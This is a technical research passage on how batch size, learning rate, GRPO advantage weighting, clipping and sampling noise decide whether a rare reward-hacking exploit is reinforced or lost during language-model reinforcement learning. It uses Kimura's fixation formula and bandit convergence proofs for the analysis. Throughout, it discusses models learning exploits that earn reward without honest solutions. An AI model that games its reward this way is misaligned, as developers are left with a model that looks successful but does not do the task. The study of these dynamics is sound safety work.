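Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, tested the square-root rule by training a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO. They made one update per batch, sampled 8 rollouts per prompt and varied the number of prompts from 64 to 4,096. Under this rule, runs with 64 to 1,024 prompts per batch (512 to 8,192 rollouts) had similar accuracy after the same total number of rollouts. With 2,048 or more prompts, the model needed about 60% more rollouts to reach the target accuracy. Results were similar with PPO, a method that trains a second network to predict rewards, but the pattern stopped holding at a batch size somewhere between 2,048 and 4,096 rollouts.

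Li, Wang and colleagues also doubled the batch from 128 to 256 prompts without changing the learning rate, and the model then needed 67% more rollouts. For this change, plain gradient descent predicts the same number of steps as before, while the Adam formula predicts 71% as many when noise dominates. They measured between 75% and 83%, which is closer to the Adam figure, although the comparison rests on one pair of runs with widely spaced evaluations.

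They also trained with 128 prompts and 8 rollouts per prompt, then with 64 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt, and repeated the comparison with twice as many total rollouts. Runs with the same total learned at similar speeds and had gradients of similar length, so they conclude that the relevant batch size is prompts times rollouts per prompt. However, their sampler favoured prompts that the model solved about half the time, and on such prompts GRPO gives a success nearly the same advantage at either group size. We can therefore infer little from this result about an exploit that is the only success in its group.

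Li, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Two Clocks*, studied the more common practice of making several updates from one set of rollouts. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO, mostly with eight updates per set. Under the square-root rule, training did about as well per rollout with sets of 1,536 rollouts as with sets of 512, but was slower with larger sets. The critical batch size fell from about 9,000 rollouts to about 2,000 as the learning rate rose tenfold. Training with larger batches takes fewer, longer steps, and longer steps lose more of their progress on a curved loss.

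Repeated updates do not fully explain the slowdown, because even with one update per set, training with 4,096 rollouts took 20% to 45% more data than training with 512 to reach the same accuracy. Li, Wang and colleagues found that the square-root rule held approximately over a similar range with a much larger model and different data, so the range in which it works probably varies between models and tasks.

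Li, Quan and colleagues also measured the gradient noise scale. The average gradient was too small to distinguish from noise even over a whole set of rollouts, which puts the noise scale above 60,000 rollouts. A single update used only 64 or 512. This supports the square-root rule's assumption that noise dominates the gradient.

Even when noise dominates, the average push can determine how a run ends, because it keeps adding up in one direction while noise spreads over many. The paper calls this average push "drift". Without PPO's limit on probability changes, which GRPO also uses, many of the paper's runs eventually collapsed. At a fixed batch size, the number of rollouts before collapse should be proportional to 1/η if the accumulating average push causes it, and to 1/η² if a random walk does. Across 21 runs, the fitted power of 1/η was 0.64 to 0.72, much closer to the 1 expected from an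 average push than to the 2 expected from a random walk.

Other studies give less complete evidence. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a detection score rose from 0.18 to 0.81 between batch sizes of 128 and 1,024, then levelled off at 0.85. The gain could come from more data instead of less noise unless both runs trained on the same total number of rollouts. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compares PPO with GRPO on mathematics at batch sizes from 4 to 4,096. It finds the qualitative pattern that a noise-scale analysis predicts, but warns that reused data, averaging over tokens and AdamW (a version of Adam) weaken the link between the two. Outside policy-gradient training, *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) finds little correlation between the critical batch size estimated from the noise scale and the best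 batch size for algorithms that learn to predict future reward.

### Reuse, clipping and correlated rollouts

When a run splits its rollouts into several minibatches, the number of rollouts per update matters, not the number sampled at once. Li, Quan and colleagues split 512 rollouts into eight updates, so each update uses only 64. If the updates are small, together they approximate one update on all 512 rollouts with eight times the learning rate. The ratio is therefore η/64 for plain gradient descent, not η/512, and η/√64 for Adam (derived here). DAPO, a variant of GRPO, makes 16 updates per set, so the gap between rollouts sampled and rollouts per update can be larger still.

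A second pass over the same rollouts adds no new evidence about which behaviour earns more. It roughly doubles the total step, including the part due to chance, so it affects the balance between selection and drift much as doubling η would. Both passes reinforce any exploit that happened to appear in the rollouts, but the second adds no chance of finding one that didn't.

PPO-style clipping limits this effect. The algorithm compares the current probability of each token (a word or part of a word) with its probability when the model wrote the rollout. In Li, Quan and colleagues' runs, a token with a positive advantage stopped contributing to the update once its probability had risen by 28%, and one with a negative advantage stopped once its probability had fallen by 20%. Clipping does not affect the first update after sampling, because the probabilities have not yet changed.

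Clipping removed few tokens, but their combined gradient was large. At the highest learning rate in this comparison, clipping removed about 0.5% of the tokens in the larger batch, and the norm of their gradient was at least half that of the full gradient. In the smaller batch, it removed 0.05% of the tokens, and the norm of their gradient was 10% to 20% that of the full gradient.

Clipping could affect rare behaviours more than common ones. In a softmax, a small increase in a token's own score raises the logarithm of its probability p by 1 − p times as much, so an improbable token reaches the clipping limit sooner than a nearly certain one. If an exploit depends on an improbable token, clipping weakens both selection for the exploit and drift within one set of rollouts. The limit resets with the next set, so clipping slows the exploit's growth but doesn't cap its final probability.

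Gradient-norm clipping, a separate technique, shrinks a batch's whole gradient when the gradient's length exceeds a fixed cap. If noise dominates and the cap applies at every step, all steps have the same length, and plain gradient descent then also follows η/√B (derived here). With Adam, shrinking every gradient by the same factor has almost no effect, because the number Adam divides by shrinks by that factor too. Clipping then reduces the influence only of unusually long gradients, which a batch with a rare, heavily weighted success may well produce. Li, Quan and colleagues turned clipping off in most runs because a fixed cap acts differently at different batch sizes.

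Rollouts for the same prompt can also resemble each other. If the contributions of any two of them have correlation ρ, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the equivalent number of independent rollouts:

B_eff = B/(1 + (G − 1)ρ)

With 256 rollouts in groups of 16, a correlation of 0.1 within each group reduces the effective number of rollouts to about 102. Subtracting the group's average reward removes some of this correlation, because a prompt that is easy for all 16 rollouts no longer raises all 16 advantages. Li, Wang and colleagues measured similar gradient lengths at group sizes of 8 and 16, which suggests that the remaining correlation was small in their runs, at least for the gradient as a whole.

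### From the nominal learning rate to log-odds

The nominal learning rate for language models, typically around 0.000001, measures how far Adam moves each parameter. The formula for Ne depends instead on how far the exploit's log-odds move, and many small parameter changes can add up to a large change in the probability of a text. Putting the nominal rate into the formula would therefore misleadingly give an enormous population and hardly any selection.

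The conversion depends on the model. To first order, an update changes the exploit's log-odds by each parameter's change times the log-odds' sensitivity to that parameter, summed over all parameters. Li, Quan and colleagues ran the same training on a mathematics model and a general assistant of the same size and family. At the same nominal learning rate, token probabilities spread 2.7 times as far (on a logarithmic scale) in the general model, and its stable learning rates were about ten times lower. Two runs with the same η and B can therefore have different effective population sizes.

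A more useful quantity is h, the amount by which one sampled exploit raises the exploit's log-odds. In the one-parameter softmax policy, an exploit rollout with advantage A gives h = ηA/B, so the learning rate to use in the formulas for a real network is hB/A. For a rare exploit that always gets the same advantage, selection raises the log-odds by 1 after about 1/h sampled exploits. Random variation in the number of sampled exploits adds a variance of h to the log-odds (derived here, ignoring the effect of other rollouts).

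Suppose, for illustration, that h is 0.02. Then 50 sampled exploits raise the log-odds by 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. At p = 0.001 and 256 rollouts per step, sampling 50 exploits takes about 200 steps at the initial rate. If h were 0.5, two sampled exploits would raise the log-odds by 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

### How GRPO weights a rare success

Because GRPO normalises rewards within each group, the advantage of a success depends on how many other rollouts in the group succeed. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and k of the G rollouts earn 1. The group's mean reward is k/G and its standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, so each success gets the advantage

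A = (1 − k/G) / (√(k(G − k))/G) = √((G − k)/k)

A lone success gets √(G − 1), and each failure in its group gets −1/√(G − 1). At G = 16, this is 3.9 for the success and −0.26 for each failure. (Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which lowers a lone success slightly, to 3.75.)

| Rollouts in the group that earn full reward | Advantage of each at G = 16 | Advantage of each at G = 64 |
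|---|---|---|
| One | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| A quarter | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Half | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Three quarters | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| All | 0 | 0 |

A larger group increases the advantage of an exploit only if successes are rare. On a prompt that the model often solves honestly, the honest solutions get the same advantage as the exploit. If every rollout earns full reward, the standard deviation and all the differences from the mean are zero, so the exploit gets no advantage. Programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. At an honest success rate of 90%, the other 15 rollouts in a group of 16 all succeed about 21% of the time, which leaves a sampled exploit with zero advantage. In a group of 64, this happens about 0.13% of the time.

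Under GRPO, exploits therefore gain most on prompts that the model can't yet solve. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the effect of reward size described earlier, since doubling every reward leaves the advantages unchanged.

For large groups, Rad and colleagues give a formula for the gap in advantage between two kinds of answer. If only the exploit ever earns a reward, the gap is 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the exploit's frequency, or about 32 at p = 0.001. A group of 16 can't produce a gap that large, because a lone success gets an advantage of at most 3.9. The formula assumes that the group's standard deviation matches the policy's, but most groups of 16 contain no exploit and have a standard deviation of zero. For groups of 16 at p = 0.001, the formula overstates selection by a factor of about eight (derived here).

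Now suppose a group rarely contains more than one exploit and all its other rollouts fail. If G quadruples while the number of prompts P stays the same, a step contains four times as many exploits on average, each with about twice the advantage. The update averages over four times as many rollouts, so each exploit contributes about half as much to it. Under plain gradient descent, selection per step therefore roughly doubles. The variance from sampling exploits stays about the same, since it is proportional to the number of exploits times the square of each one's contribution. Drift therefore becomes weaker relative to selection, though its absolute size barely changes.

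The result depends on the optimiser and on what else changes. This table gives the factors (derived here) for each case. The Adam columns assume that noise dominates and that the nominal learning rate stays the same unless stated otherwise.

| Change in settings | Selection, plain gradient descent | Ne·s, plain gradient descent | Selection, Adam | Ne·s, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four times the prompts | × 1 | × 4 | × 2 | × 2 |
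| Four times the rollouts per prompt | × 2 | × 2 | × 4 | × 1 |
| Four times the rollouts per prompt, a quarter of the prompts | × 2 | × ½ | × 2 | × ½ |
| Half the learning rate | × ½ | × 2 | × ½ | × 2 |
| Two passes over each set of rollouts | × 2 | × ½ | × 2 | × ½ |

Selection here means the average rise in the exploit's log-odds per set of rollouts, at the same p and before any clipping. For a rare exploit on hard prompts, the number of prompts corresponds more closely to population size than the total number of rollouts does. Under Adam, more rollouts per prompt (G) speed up selection but don't make it more reliable relative to drift. Li, Wang and colleagues found that only the total number of rollouts matters, which is compatible with this because the advantage hardly depends on G on prompts with a success rate near one half.

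### How often a step contains an exploit

Reward can reinforce an exploit only in steps that sample it. If each rollout independently has probability p of being an exploit, a step of B rollouts contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^B. At p = 0.001, this probability is 23% for 256 rollouts and 64% for 1,024.

The larger batch doesn't find exploits faster per rollout, since four steps of 256 also have a 64% chance of containing at least one. But batch size does affect how strongly a single exploit changes the policy in one update. It also affects when the policy changes. All rollouts in the batch of 1,024 come from the same policy, whereas smaller batches update the policy after every 256 rollouts, so an exploit found in the first step is slightly more probable in the second. Measuring how much extra rollouts change the onset of reward hacking in practice would require repeated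 runs.

Exploits are unlikely to be equally available on every prompt. Suppose one prompt in 100 allows the exploit, and each rollout on such a prompt has a 0.1 probability of using it, so the overall probability is still 0.001. A step with 16 prompts and 16 rollouts each then has a 12% chance of containing an exploit, compared with 23% if every prompt had the same exploit probability. With 4 prompts and 64 rollouts each, the chance is 4%. The average number of exploits per step is the same in all three cases, but clustered exploits each get a smaller advantage than a lone one. A group of 64 on a prompt that allows the exploit contains about six exploits. If all other rollouts fail, each exploit gets an advantage of about 3, while a lone exploit would get 7.9.

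Some training programs also discard groups in which every rollout has the same reward and sample new prompts until the batch is full. Li, Wang and colleagues used such a filter and counted only the rollouts that passed it. If the filter discards half the groups, a nominal batch of 256 draws on about 512 sampled rollouts. Because the filter removes every group with no success but keeps every group whose only success is an exploit, the exploit is more common in the training batch than in the policy's output. The chance of sampling an exploit in a given step depends on the number of rollouts before filtering.

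## When does noise remove a sampled exploit instead of letting it grow?

A policy may lose an exploit after sampling it. The exploit's reward may vary from rollout to rollout, honest rollouts also move the policy, and a few unlucky updates can push the exploit's probability back down. Population genetics has a formula for how often chance eliminates a favourable gene variant. The formula also applies to updates made directly on probabilities, but it is misleading for the ordinary softmax update.

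### Kimura's formula

Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, calculated a variant's chance of taking over from the mean and the variance of the change in its frequency per generation. In the Wright-Fisher model with weak selection, these are sp(1 − p) and p(1 − p)/Ne. The factor p(1 − p) cancels in their ratio, and as a result the quantity exp(−2Ne·s·p) stays constant on average while p moves up and down. It starts at exp(−2Ne·s·p0). It ends at exp(−2Ne·s) if the variant takes over, which happens with probability u, and at 1 if the variant disappears. Setting the starting value equal to the average final value gives

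u = (1 − exp(−2Ne·s·p0)) / (1 − exp(−2Ne·s))

Kimura's formula has a 4 where this one has a 2, because he considered species that carry two copies of each gene. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* (Joshi, Halder and colleagues, 2026) gives the single-copy form. When s is far below 1/Ne, the chance of takeover is the starting frequency, as for a neutral variant.

For the direct update on probabilities, Ne·s is BΔ/(ηV). Suppose the reward gap Δ is 0.1, the advantage variance V is 1 and the exploit starts at 1 in 100. The formula then gives these chances of takeover:

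| Learning rate | Batch size | Ne·s | Threshold frequency p* | Chance that the exploit takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 16 | 6.3% | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 64 | 64 | 1.6% | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 256 | 256 | 0.4% | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 8 | 12.5% | 0.15 |

The threshold frequency p* comes from comparing the two forces over the time selection needs to make a real difference. In 1/s steps, selection multiplies the odds of a rare exploit by about 2.7. Over the same steps, drift adds a variance of about p/(Ne·s) to the frequency. Its standard deviation equals p itself when p = 1/(Ne·s), so

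p* = ηV/(BΔ)

The share of runs in which an exploit takes over rises gradually, from about 18% when it starts at a tenth of p* to about 86% when it starts at p*. According to *Fixation probability of a beneficial mutation conferring decreased generation time*, once a beneficial mutation is common enough, a deterministic model describes its further rise well.

### When the formula fails

Kimura assumed many small changes, but at B = 16 in the example, one exploit rollout with an advantage of 1 moves p by about 0.006, more than half its starting value. Suppose the advantages are normally distributed and any step that would take p to zero or below counts as loss. Following the sampled exploits one at a time then gives a chance of takeover of about 0.35 instead of 0.27, and about 0.24 instead of 0.15 at the doubled learning rate (derived here, with a standard correction for random walks that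 overshoot a boundary). At B = 256 the steps are small enough that the chance stays at 0.99. Biologists have a similar problem when selection is strong. *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes* points out that Kimura's kind of approximation takes s to be of order 1/N, and uses branching processes, which follow the descendants of individual copies, for stronger selection.

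Kimura's formula is also accurate only when the reward gap is small compared with the reward noise, √V. Suppose instead that the exploit always earns 1, an honest attempt always earns 0, and the baseline is the policy's average reward. Exploit rollouts then have positive advantages and honest ones have negative advantages, so every rollout raises p and the exploit cannot be lost. With η = 0.1, B = 16 and V at its starting value, the formula still gives a 4% chance of loss (derived here). The variance here comes from occasional large upward jumps in p, but the formula treats downward jumps as equally likely.

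The baseline therefore matters beyond its effect on variance. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied the natural policy gradient with two actions, one that always earns 1 and one that always earns 0. They set the baseline to −1, so even the worse action had a positive advantage and became more likely each time the policy chose it. They ran 100 simulations of 200 steps at each of three learning rates, and the share of runs that settled on the worse action rose with the learning rate, from 5% to 14% to 22%.

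The chance that the policy never samples the better action has a proven lower bound, which is 0.90 for a starting probability of 1 in 100 and a learning rate of 0.1. Each time the policy chooses the worse action, the better one's log-odds fall by at least 0.1, so its odds shrink geometrically. Over an endless run of worse choices, those odds add up to only about 0.1 expected samples of the better action.

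A baseline between 0 and 1 reverses the result, because sampling either action then pushes the policy towards the better one. Chung and colleagues compared pairs of baselines equally far above and below the minimum-variance baseline. Both baselines in a pair produce the same variance, but the policy can converge to the worse action only when the baseline is far enough below the minimum-variance one. Kimura's formula, which uses only the mean and the variance, would give both baselines in a pair the same chance of losing the better action.

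### The ordinary softmax update

Under the ordinary update, the exploit's log-odds change by ηΔp(1 − p) per step on average, with variance η²Vp(1 − p)/B. The factor p(1 − p) appears in both, so it affects how fast the log-odds move but not how far chance can carry them against selection. Apart from this changing speed, the log-odds follow a random walk with a constant upward tendency. If V is constant and the steps are small, a standard result for such walks gives the chance that the log-odds ever fall by L below their starting value (derived here):

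exp(−2LBΔ/(ηV))

In the example with B = 16, this is exp(−32L). The log-odds have a 4% chance of ever falling by 0.1, which would lower the exploit's probability from 1% to about 0.9%, and about a 1 in 10¹⁴ chance of ever falling by 1, which would lower the probability to about 0.4%. Under the direct update with the same settings, the exploit disappears in most runs.

Under the direct update, a single bad reward can nearly wipe out a rare exploit, whereas the ordinary update limits how far one rollout can move the log-odds. In population genetics terms, the ordinary update has a very large effective population size (Ne) when the exploit is rare. Joshi and colleagues find that population size affects a variant's fate far more while the variant is rare than later.

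The exponent is half as large if each behaviour has its own softmax score, because every update then raises one score and lowers the other. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) uses separate scores in this way. In the example, the chance of a fall of 1 becomes about 1 in 9 million, which is still negligible.

This protection comes with a slow start. In the example, selection raises the log-odds of an exploit at 1 in 100 by only 0.0001 per step. Without noise, the exploit needs about 10,800 steps to reach a probability of one half, with nearly half of those steps taking it from 1% to 2%. Under the direct update, an exploit that survives needs about 460 steps (derived here).

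In a table-like model, where each behaviour has its own score and shares no parameters with the others, a rare exploit goes unsampled at most steps. If its probability p is 1 in 100,000 and each step has 16 rollouts, the first sample takes 6,250 steps on average. Until then, the honest rollouts hardly change the exploit's log-odds, because their effect is proportional to p. If the sampled exploit has a positive advantage, as a lone success in a GRPO group does, the update makes the exploit slightly more likely to be sampled again, and later updates rarely undo that gain.

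### Selection for a more common rival

With more than two behaviours, an exploit can become less likely even without noise. On average, the softmax update changes each behaviour's score by η times its probability times the difference between its reward and the policy's average reward. The score of a common behaviour with an above-average reward therefore rises faster than that of a rare one with a slightly better reward.

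For example, suppose an exploit with a probability of 1% earns a reward of 1, an honest method with a probability of 30% earns 0.9, and the remaining 69% is spread over 69 different wrong answers that earn nothing. At a learning rate of 0.1, the exploit's probability falls by about 0.5% of its value per step, even though the exploit earns the highest reward (derived here). If the wrong answers all counted as one behaviour with a single score, that score would fall quickly and free enough probability for the exploit's to rise by about 0.8% of its value per step. In both cases the honest method pulls further ahead of the exploit. The exploit can begin to catch up only when most of the wrong answers have gone and the average reward approaches 0.9, and by then it may be very rare.

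Lattimore shows that noise makes this worse. His example has two good actions, whose expected rewards differ by a small gap Δ, and many much worse ones, all starting at equal probability. While the bad actions lose probability, the two good ones are almost indistinguishable, and whichever gets ahead by chance gains faster. Unless the learning rate is on the order of Δ² or smaller, the policy in effect picks one of the two at random. The better action may then have to recover from a very low probability. The number of bad actions this construction needs grows only with the logarithm of the run's length.

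### Noise from unrelated rollouts

In a language model, rollouts on unrelated problems also push the exploit's log-odds up or down, because all rollouts change the same parameters. The interference noise κ is the variance of this push per rollout. Averaged over a batch, these pushes add variance η²κ/B to the log-odds at every step.

This noise does not shrink as the exploit becomes rarer, unlike the noise in the table-like model. The exploit's own softmax score contributes a variance of about Vp per rollout, which in the example is 0.01 when the exploit's probability is 1 in 100 and 0.0001 when it is 1 in 10,000. If the exploit is rare enough, even a small κ is larger than this variance.

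Selection, meanwhile, needs about 1/(ηΔp) steps to raise a rare exploit's log-odds by 1. Over those steps, interference adds a variance of ηκ/(BΔp). Setting this equal to 1 gives a new threshold frequency (derived here, with κ held constant):

p* ≈ ηκ/(BΔ)

The formula is the same as for the direct update, with κ in place of V. If κ is 0.1 in the running example, p* is about 0.6% at B = 16 and about 0.04% at B = 256. Selection largely determines the exploit's course above this threshold, while the log-odds drift almost at random below it. κ depends on the network and the training tasks, and the two-behaviour model does not determine it. For a real network, η must also be the rate on the log-odds scale, not the nominal learning rate.

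Kimura studied a biological version of this noise, in which the selection coefficient varies at random from generation to generation, for instance because of the weather. This variation affects all carriers of a variant at once, so a larger population does not average it out. The resulting variance in frequency is proportional to p²(1 − p)², as it is for interference noise. Kimura found that a variant that is favourable on average can disappear even from a very large population if the average selection coefficient is less than half the coefficient's variance. If the average is one tenth of the variance and the variant starts at a frequency of 1%, it takes over in only about 3% of cases.

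The analogy is inexact because Kimura held the average selection coefficient constant, whereas under the softmax update selection also weakens as the exploit becomes rarer, so a rare enough exploit always falls below the threshold. A larger batch reduces interference noise because the pushes come from separate rollouts. Unrelated training can also push an exploit consistently in one direction, for example by teaching the model a style that makes the exploit more natural. This consistent push does not average out, so it acts like additional selection and belongs in the mean change, not in κ.

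### Loss in a run of limited length

Because a softmax policy never gives a behaviour a probability of exactly zero, loss needs a practical definition. Kimura met the same difficulty with fluctuating selection, where a frequency can come ever closer to 0 or 1 without reaching it, and spoke of "quasifixation". For training, an exploit counts as lost when its probability is so low that the policy is unlikely to sample it in the rest of the run. A possible criterion is that the expected number of exploit rollouts still to come is below 0.05:

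p × B × (remaining steps) < 0.05

If the probability p of sampling an exploit in one rollout stays below about 4 in 10 million, the chance of seeing the exploit again in 500 more steps of 256 rollouts is below 5%. This limit on p rises as the run approaches its end because fewer rollouts remain, so anyone who calls an exploit lost should give the step. Extending the run lowers the limit, which can mean that the exploit no longer counts as lost.

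Interference would have to be much stronger than in the running example to have a realistic chance of removing a rare exploit by this definition. Suppose an exploit starts at 1 in 10,000, well below the threshold frequency, in a run of 1,000 steps with 256 rollouts each. To count as lost halfway through, its log-odds must have fallen by about 5.5. If interference moves the log-odds by a standard deviation of 0.1 per step, the accumulated standard deviation after 500 steps is 2.2, and the chance of such a fall is below 1%. At 0.2 per step, the chance is about 11%. Both estimates are derived here, ignoring selection and assuming independent steps. In the running example, κ = 0.1 gives a standard deviation of only 0.008 per step at B = 16, which would hardly change the exploit's log-odds in 500 steps.

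An exploit below p* may therefore survive, even though chance affects its probability more than selection does. The run may end before either has moved the probability far, and chance is as likely to raise the log-odds by 5.5 as to lower them by that much. A rise of this size would bring the exploit to about 2.5%, where the policy samples it about six times per step and selection is about 250 times as strong as at the start.

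### Guarantees of eventual convergence

Mathematicians study the table-like model as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several actions, called arms, and observes a random reward. If the exploit has the highest mean reward, it is the best arm, so a proof that the policy finds the best arm also proves that it ends up using the exploit.

*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proves that the ordinary softmax update reaches the best arm with probability 1 if the learning rate is a small enough constant. This works because the noise fades when the policy comes close to always choosing one arm, and because no arm's probability can fall faster than in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps. The sum of 1/t over all steps is infinite, so the policy samples every arm infinitely often.

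*Small steps no more* (2025), a later paper with several of the same authors, extended the proof to every constant learning rate. Its experiments used four arms with mean rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, with ten runs of a million steps at each of four learning rates. At rates of 1 and 10, all runs found the best arm quickly. At a rate of 100, one run in ten was still stuck near a worse arm at the end, and another recovered after a long period with almost no progress. At 1,000, three in ten were still stuck. The paper's theorem implies that the stuck runs would eventually recover too, but the paper does not explain why larger rates lead to longer plateaus.

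The size of the first few steps may explain why some runs get stuck. With no baseline and a learning rate of 1,000, a single reward of 0.05 for the second-best arm puts that arm's score 50 above all the others. Each of the other arms then has a probability of about 2 in 10²². The policy would have to make more than 10²¹ choices before it could expect to sample any of them, and choosing the same arm again hardly changes the scores. Each arm starts with a probability of one quarter, and the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1, so the first sample gives a positive reward to one of the worse arms in about 21% of runs (derived here). Later samples can have the same effect, so three stuck runs out of ten is unsurprising.

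The guarantee holds in such a run because it has no time limit. If an arm's probability falls as c/t, the policy samples it about 2.3c more times each time the run becomes ten times as long. With c = 0.01, that is about one sample for every forty tenfold extensions. The total grows without limit as the run continues, but any run a developer could afford would probably contain no samples of the best arm, so the arm is lost by the practical definition.

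Starting the best arm at a low probability has a similar effect even with a small learning rate. Mei and colleagues constructed a problem in which the policy makes almost no progress for a time inversely proportional to the best arm's starting probability. In their simulations with ten arms and a learning rate of 0.01, starting the best arm at 3% or 2% produced long plateaus before its probability rose. Their bound on the speed of convergence also worsens with the inverse square of the lowest probability the best arm ever reaches.

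Results about regret, the total reward a learner misses by not always choosing the best arm, are more informative about finite runs. If regret grows only logarithmically with the run's length, the policy spends few steps on worse arms on average. Jia and Ouyang's *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) treats the update as a continuous random process. It proves eventual convergence at any constant learning rate, but logarithmic regret only when that rate is below a limit. The table compares the conditions for one sample per step, where Δ is the smallest gap between the best arm and another, d is the number of arms and R bounds the size of the reward.

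| Source | Learning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues | Δ²/(40·d^1.5·R³), with Δ the smallest gap between any two arms | Eventual convergence, with the average shortfall in reward falling as 1/t |
| *Small steps no more* | Any constant | Eventual convergence |
| Lattimore, two arms with reward variance 1 | Below Δ | Logarithmic regret |
| Lattimore, more than two arms | At most about Δ² divided by the logarithm of the run's length | Regret bound that grows with the number of arms and with 1/η |
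| Jia and Ouyang | Below 2Δ/d for reward variance 1 | Logarithmic regret |
| Jia and Ouyang | Any constant | Eventual convergence |

For two arms, the random-walk formula explains the limit (derived here). With a separate score for each arm, the chance that the log-odds eventually fall by L is exp(−LBΔ/(ηV)). The time needed to recover from such a fall grows in proportion to exp(L), because the policy samples the arm less often by the same factor. The average recovery time is therefore finite only if BΔ/(ηV) is greater than 1, which is the same as requiring the direct update's threshold frequency, ηV/(BΔ), to be below 1. With one sample per step and a variance of 1, this becomes Lattimore's condition that η be below Δ. Above the limit, every run still recovers eventually, but a few take so long that the average time is infinite.

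Even a logarithmic regret bound may be too loose to be useful for a real run. Jia and Ouyang's bound contains a term that is constant over time but grows exponentially with the number of arms. With ten arms, gaps between 0.1 and 1, a reward variance of 1 and a learning rate at half their limit, that term is about 4 × 10¹⁴ (derived here). Regret in this case grows by at most 1 per unit of time, so the bound adds no information until the run is hundreds of trillions of steps long. The bound is therefore compatible with Lattimore's example, in which the policy picks a near-best arm at random and misses reward for the whole run.

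Large steps are most harmful early in training, before the best arm is safely ahead. Both *Small steps no more* and *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) therefore suggest raising the learning rate over time, the reverse of the usual practice. If the best arm is an exploit the developer wants to avoid, training is also most likely to lose it in the early steps.

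The convergence proofs rely on assumptions that may not hold for an exploit. They assume a single best arm, and the two papers Mei co-wrote also assume that no two arms have equal mean rewards. If the exploit earns no more than a correct solution, the reward gap closes once the model solves the tasks reliably, and selection for the exploit stops. The proofs also give every arm its own score. *Small steps no more* lists policies with shared parameters as an open problem, so its guarantee does not cover interference noise.

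## Can noise alone change what a trained policy does?

If two behaviours earn the same average reward, the reward gap Δ is zero and selection between them should vanish, leaving chance as the only cause of change. Researchers have studied three such cases: several correct solutions to one problem, a verifier (an automatic grader) that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and random rewards. None is a pure test of drift, because training can consistently favour one behaviour even when the reward does not.

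### Several correct solutions to one problem

A mathematics problem often has several valid solutions, and a verifier that checks only the final answer rewards them all equally. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, conclude that GRPO keeps the ratios between the correct solutions' probabilities constant on average, so only sampling noise changes them. They describe this noise with a Wright-Fisher equation, whose variance is proportional to η/B in the full derivation (the main text omits η). Like neutral gene variants, the correct solutions should drift until one, or a small subset, has nearly all the probability.

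The noise in this Wright-Fisher equation is an assumption. At each step, the equation adds η times the difference between the sampled and true shares to the probabilities, whatever the advantages are. Drift among correct solutions therefore continues without slowing even when the policy solves the problem almost every time. In GRPO itself, drift should nearly stop at that point, because groups in which every rollout is correct don't move the policy.

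Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar also ran a small simulation with twelve possible solutions, eight of them correct. They counted a run as fixed when one solution had at least 75% of the probability and one group of similar solutions had at least 90%. With a batch size of 16, the median run of five became fixed after about 4,700 steps, while no run with a batch size of 64 became fixed within 5,000 steps.

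This agrees with the prediction that larger batches slow drift, but it doesn't confirm the equation. At the simulation's learning rate of 0.15, the equation gives an effective population size of about 700 for a batch of 16, and an average fixation time of at most about 1,300 steps (derived here from the standard formula for neutral variants). The simulation's published update rule for GRPO doesn't use the sampled counts. That rule alone would keep the ratios fixed in every run, so it is unclear how the noise entered.

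Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) explain the same kind of collapse differently in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*. They argue that GRPO reinforces whichever correct solution is already more common. In their analysis, the log ratio of two correct solutions' probabilities grows on average in proportion to the difference between those probabilities.

They tested this on a softmax policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, in five runs of 300 steps from each of three starting points:

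| Starting ratio of the three correct outputs | Share of the most likely one | Winners in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 33% | First output 3, second 1, third 1 |
| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | 41% | First output 5 |
| 4 : 2 : 1 | 57% | First output 5 |

Every run concentrated on one correct output, including those that started evenly. Neutral drift and self-reinforcement both predict an arbitrary winner from an even start, so only the second and third rows can be used to distinguish them. Under neutral drift, an output's chance of winning equals its starting share, so the favourite would have about a 1% chance of winning all five runs in the second row and a 6% chance in the third (derived here, assuming the collapse runs to completion). Self-reinforcement fits the results of this experiment much better.

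### Why the two accounts disagree

The results disagree because they use different update rules. Under the direct update on probabilities, two solutions with equal advantages grow by the same percentage on average, so their ratio stays the same. Under the ordinary softmax update with a separate score for each solution, the more common solution's score rises faster, so its probability grows by a larger percentage. This is how the honest method outpaced a rarer exploit. Biologists would call this positive frequency-dependent selection, because being common itself helps a solution grow.

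Rad and colleagues derive both results in one paper. For plain GRPO, they find that the correct mode with the highest starting probability eventually takes all the probability. Their equation for the natural-gradient variant keeps the ratios between equally rewarded modes constant. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use a natural-gradient equation for GRPO itself. They find that one mode takes all the probability under STaR, a method that trains a model on its own correct solutions. Their rule for STaR has the same form as the one Lochab and colleagues derive for GRPO.

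Lochab and colleagues compare the process to a Pólya urn, in which each ball drawn is returned with extra balls of the same colour. The analogy fits neutral drift better than it fits their result, because a colour's expected share in the classical urn never changes. Each colour gains balls, on average, in proportion to its current share.

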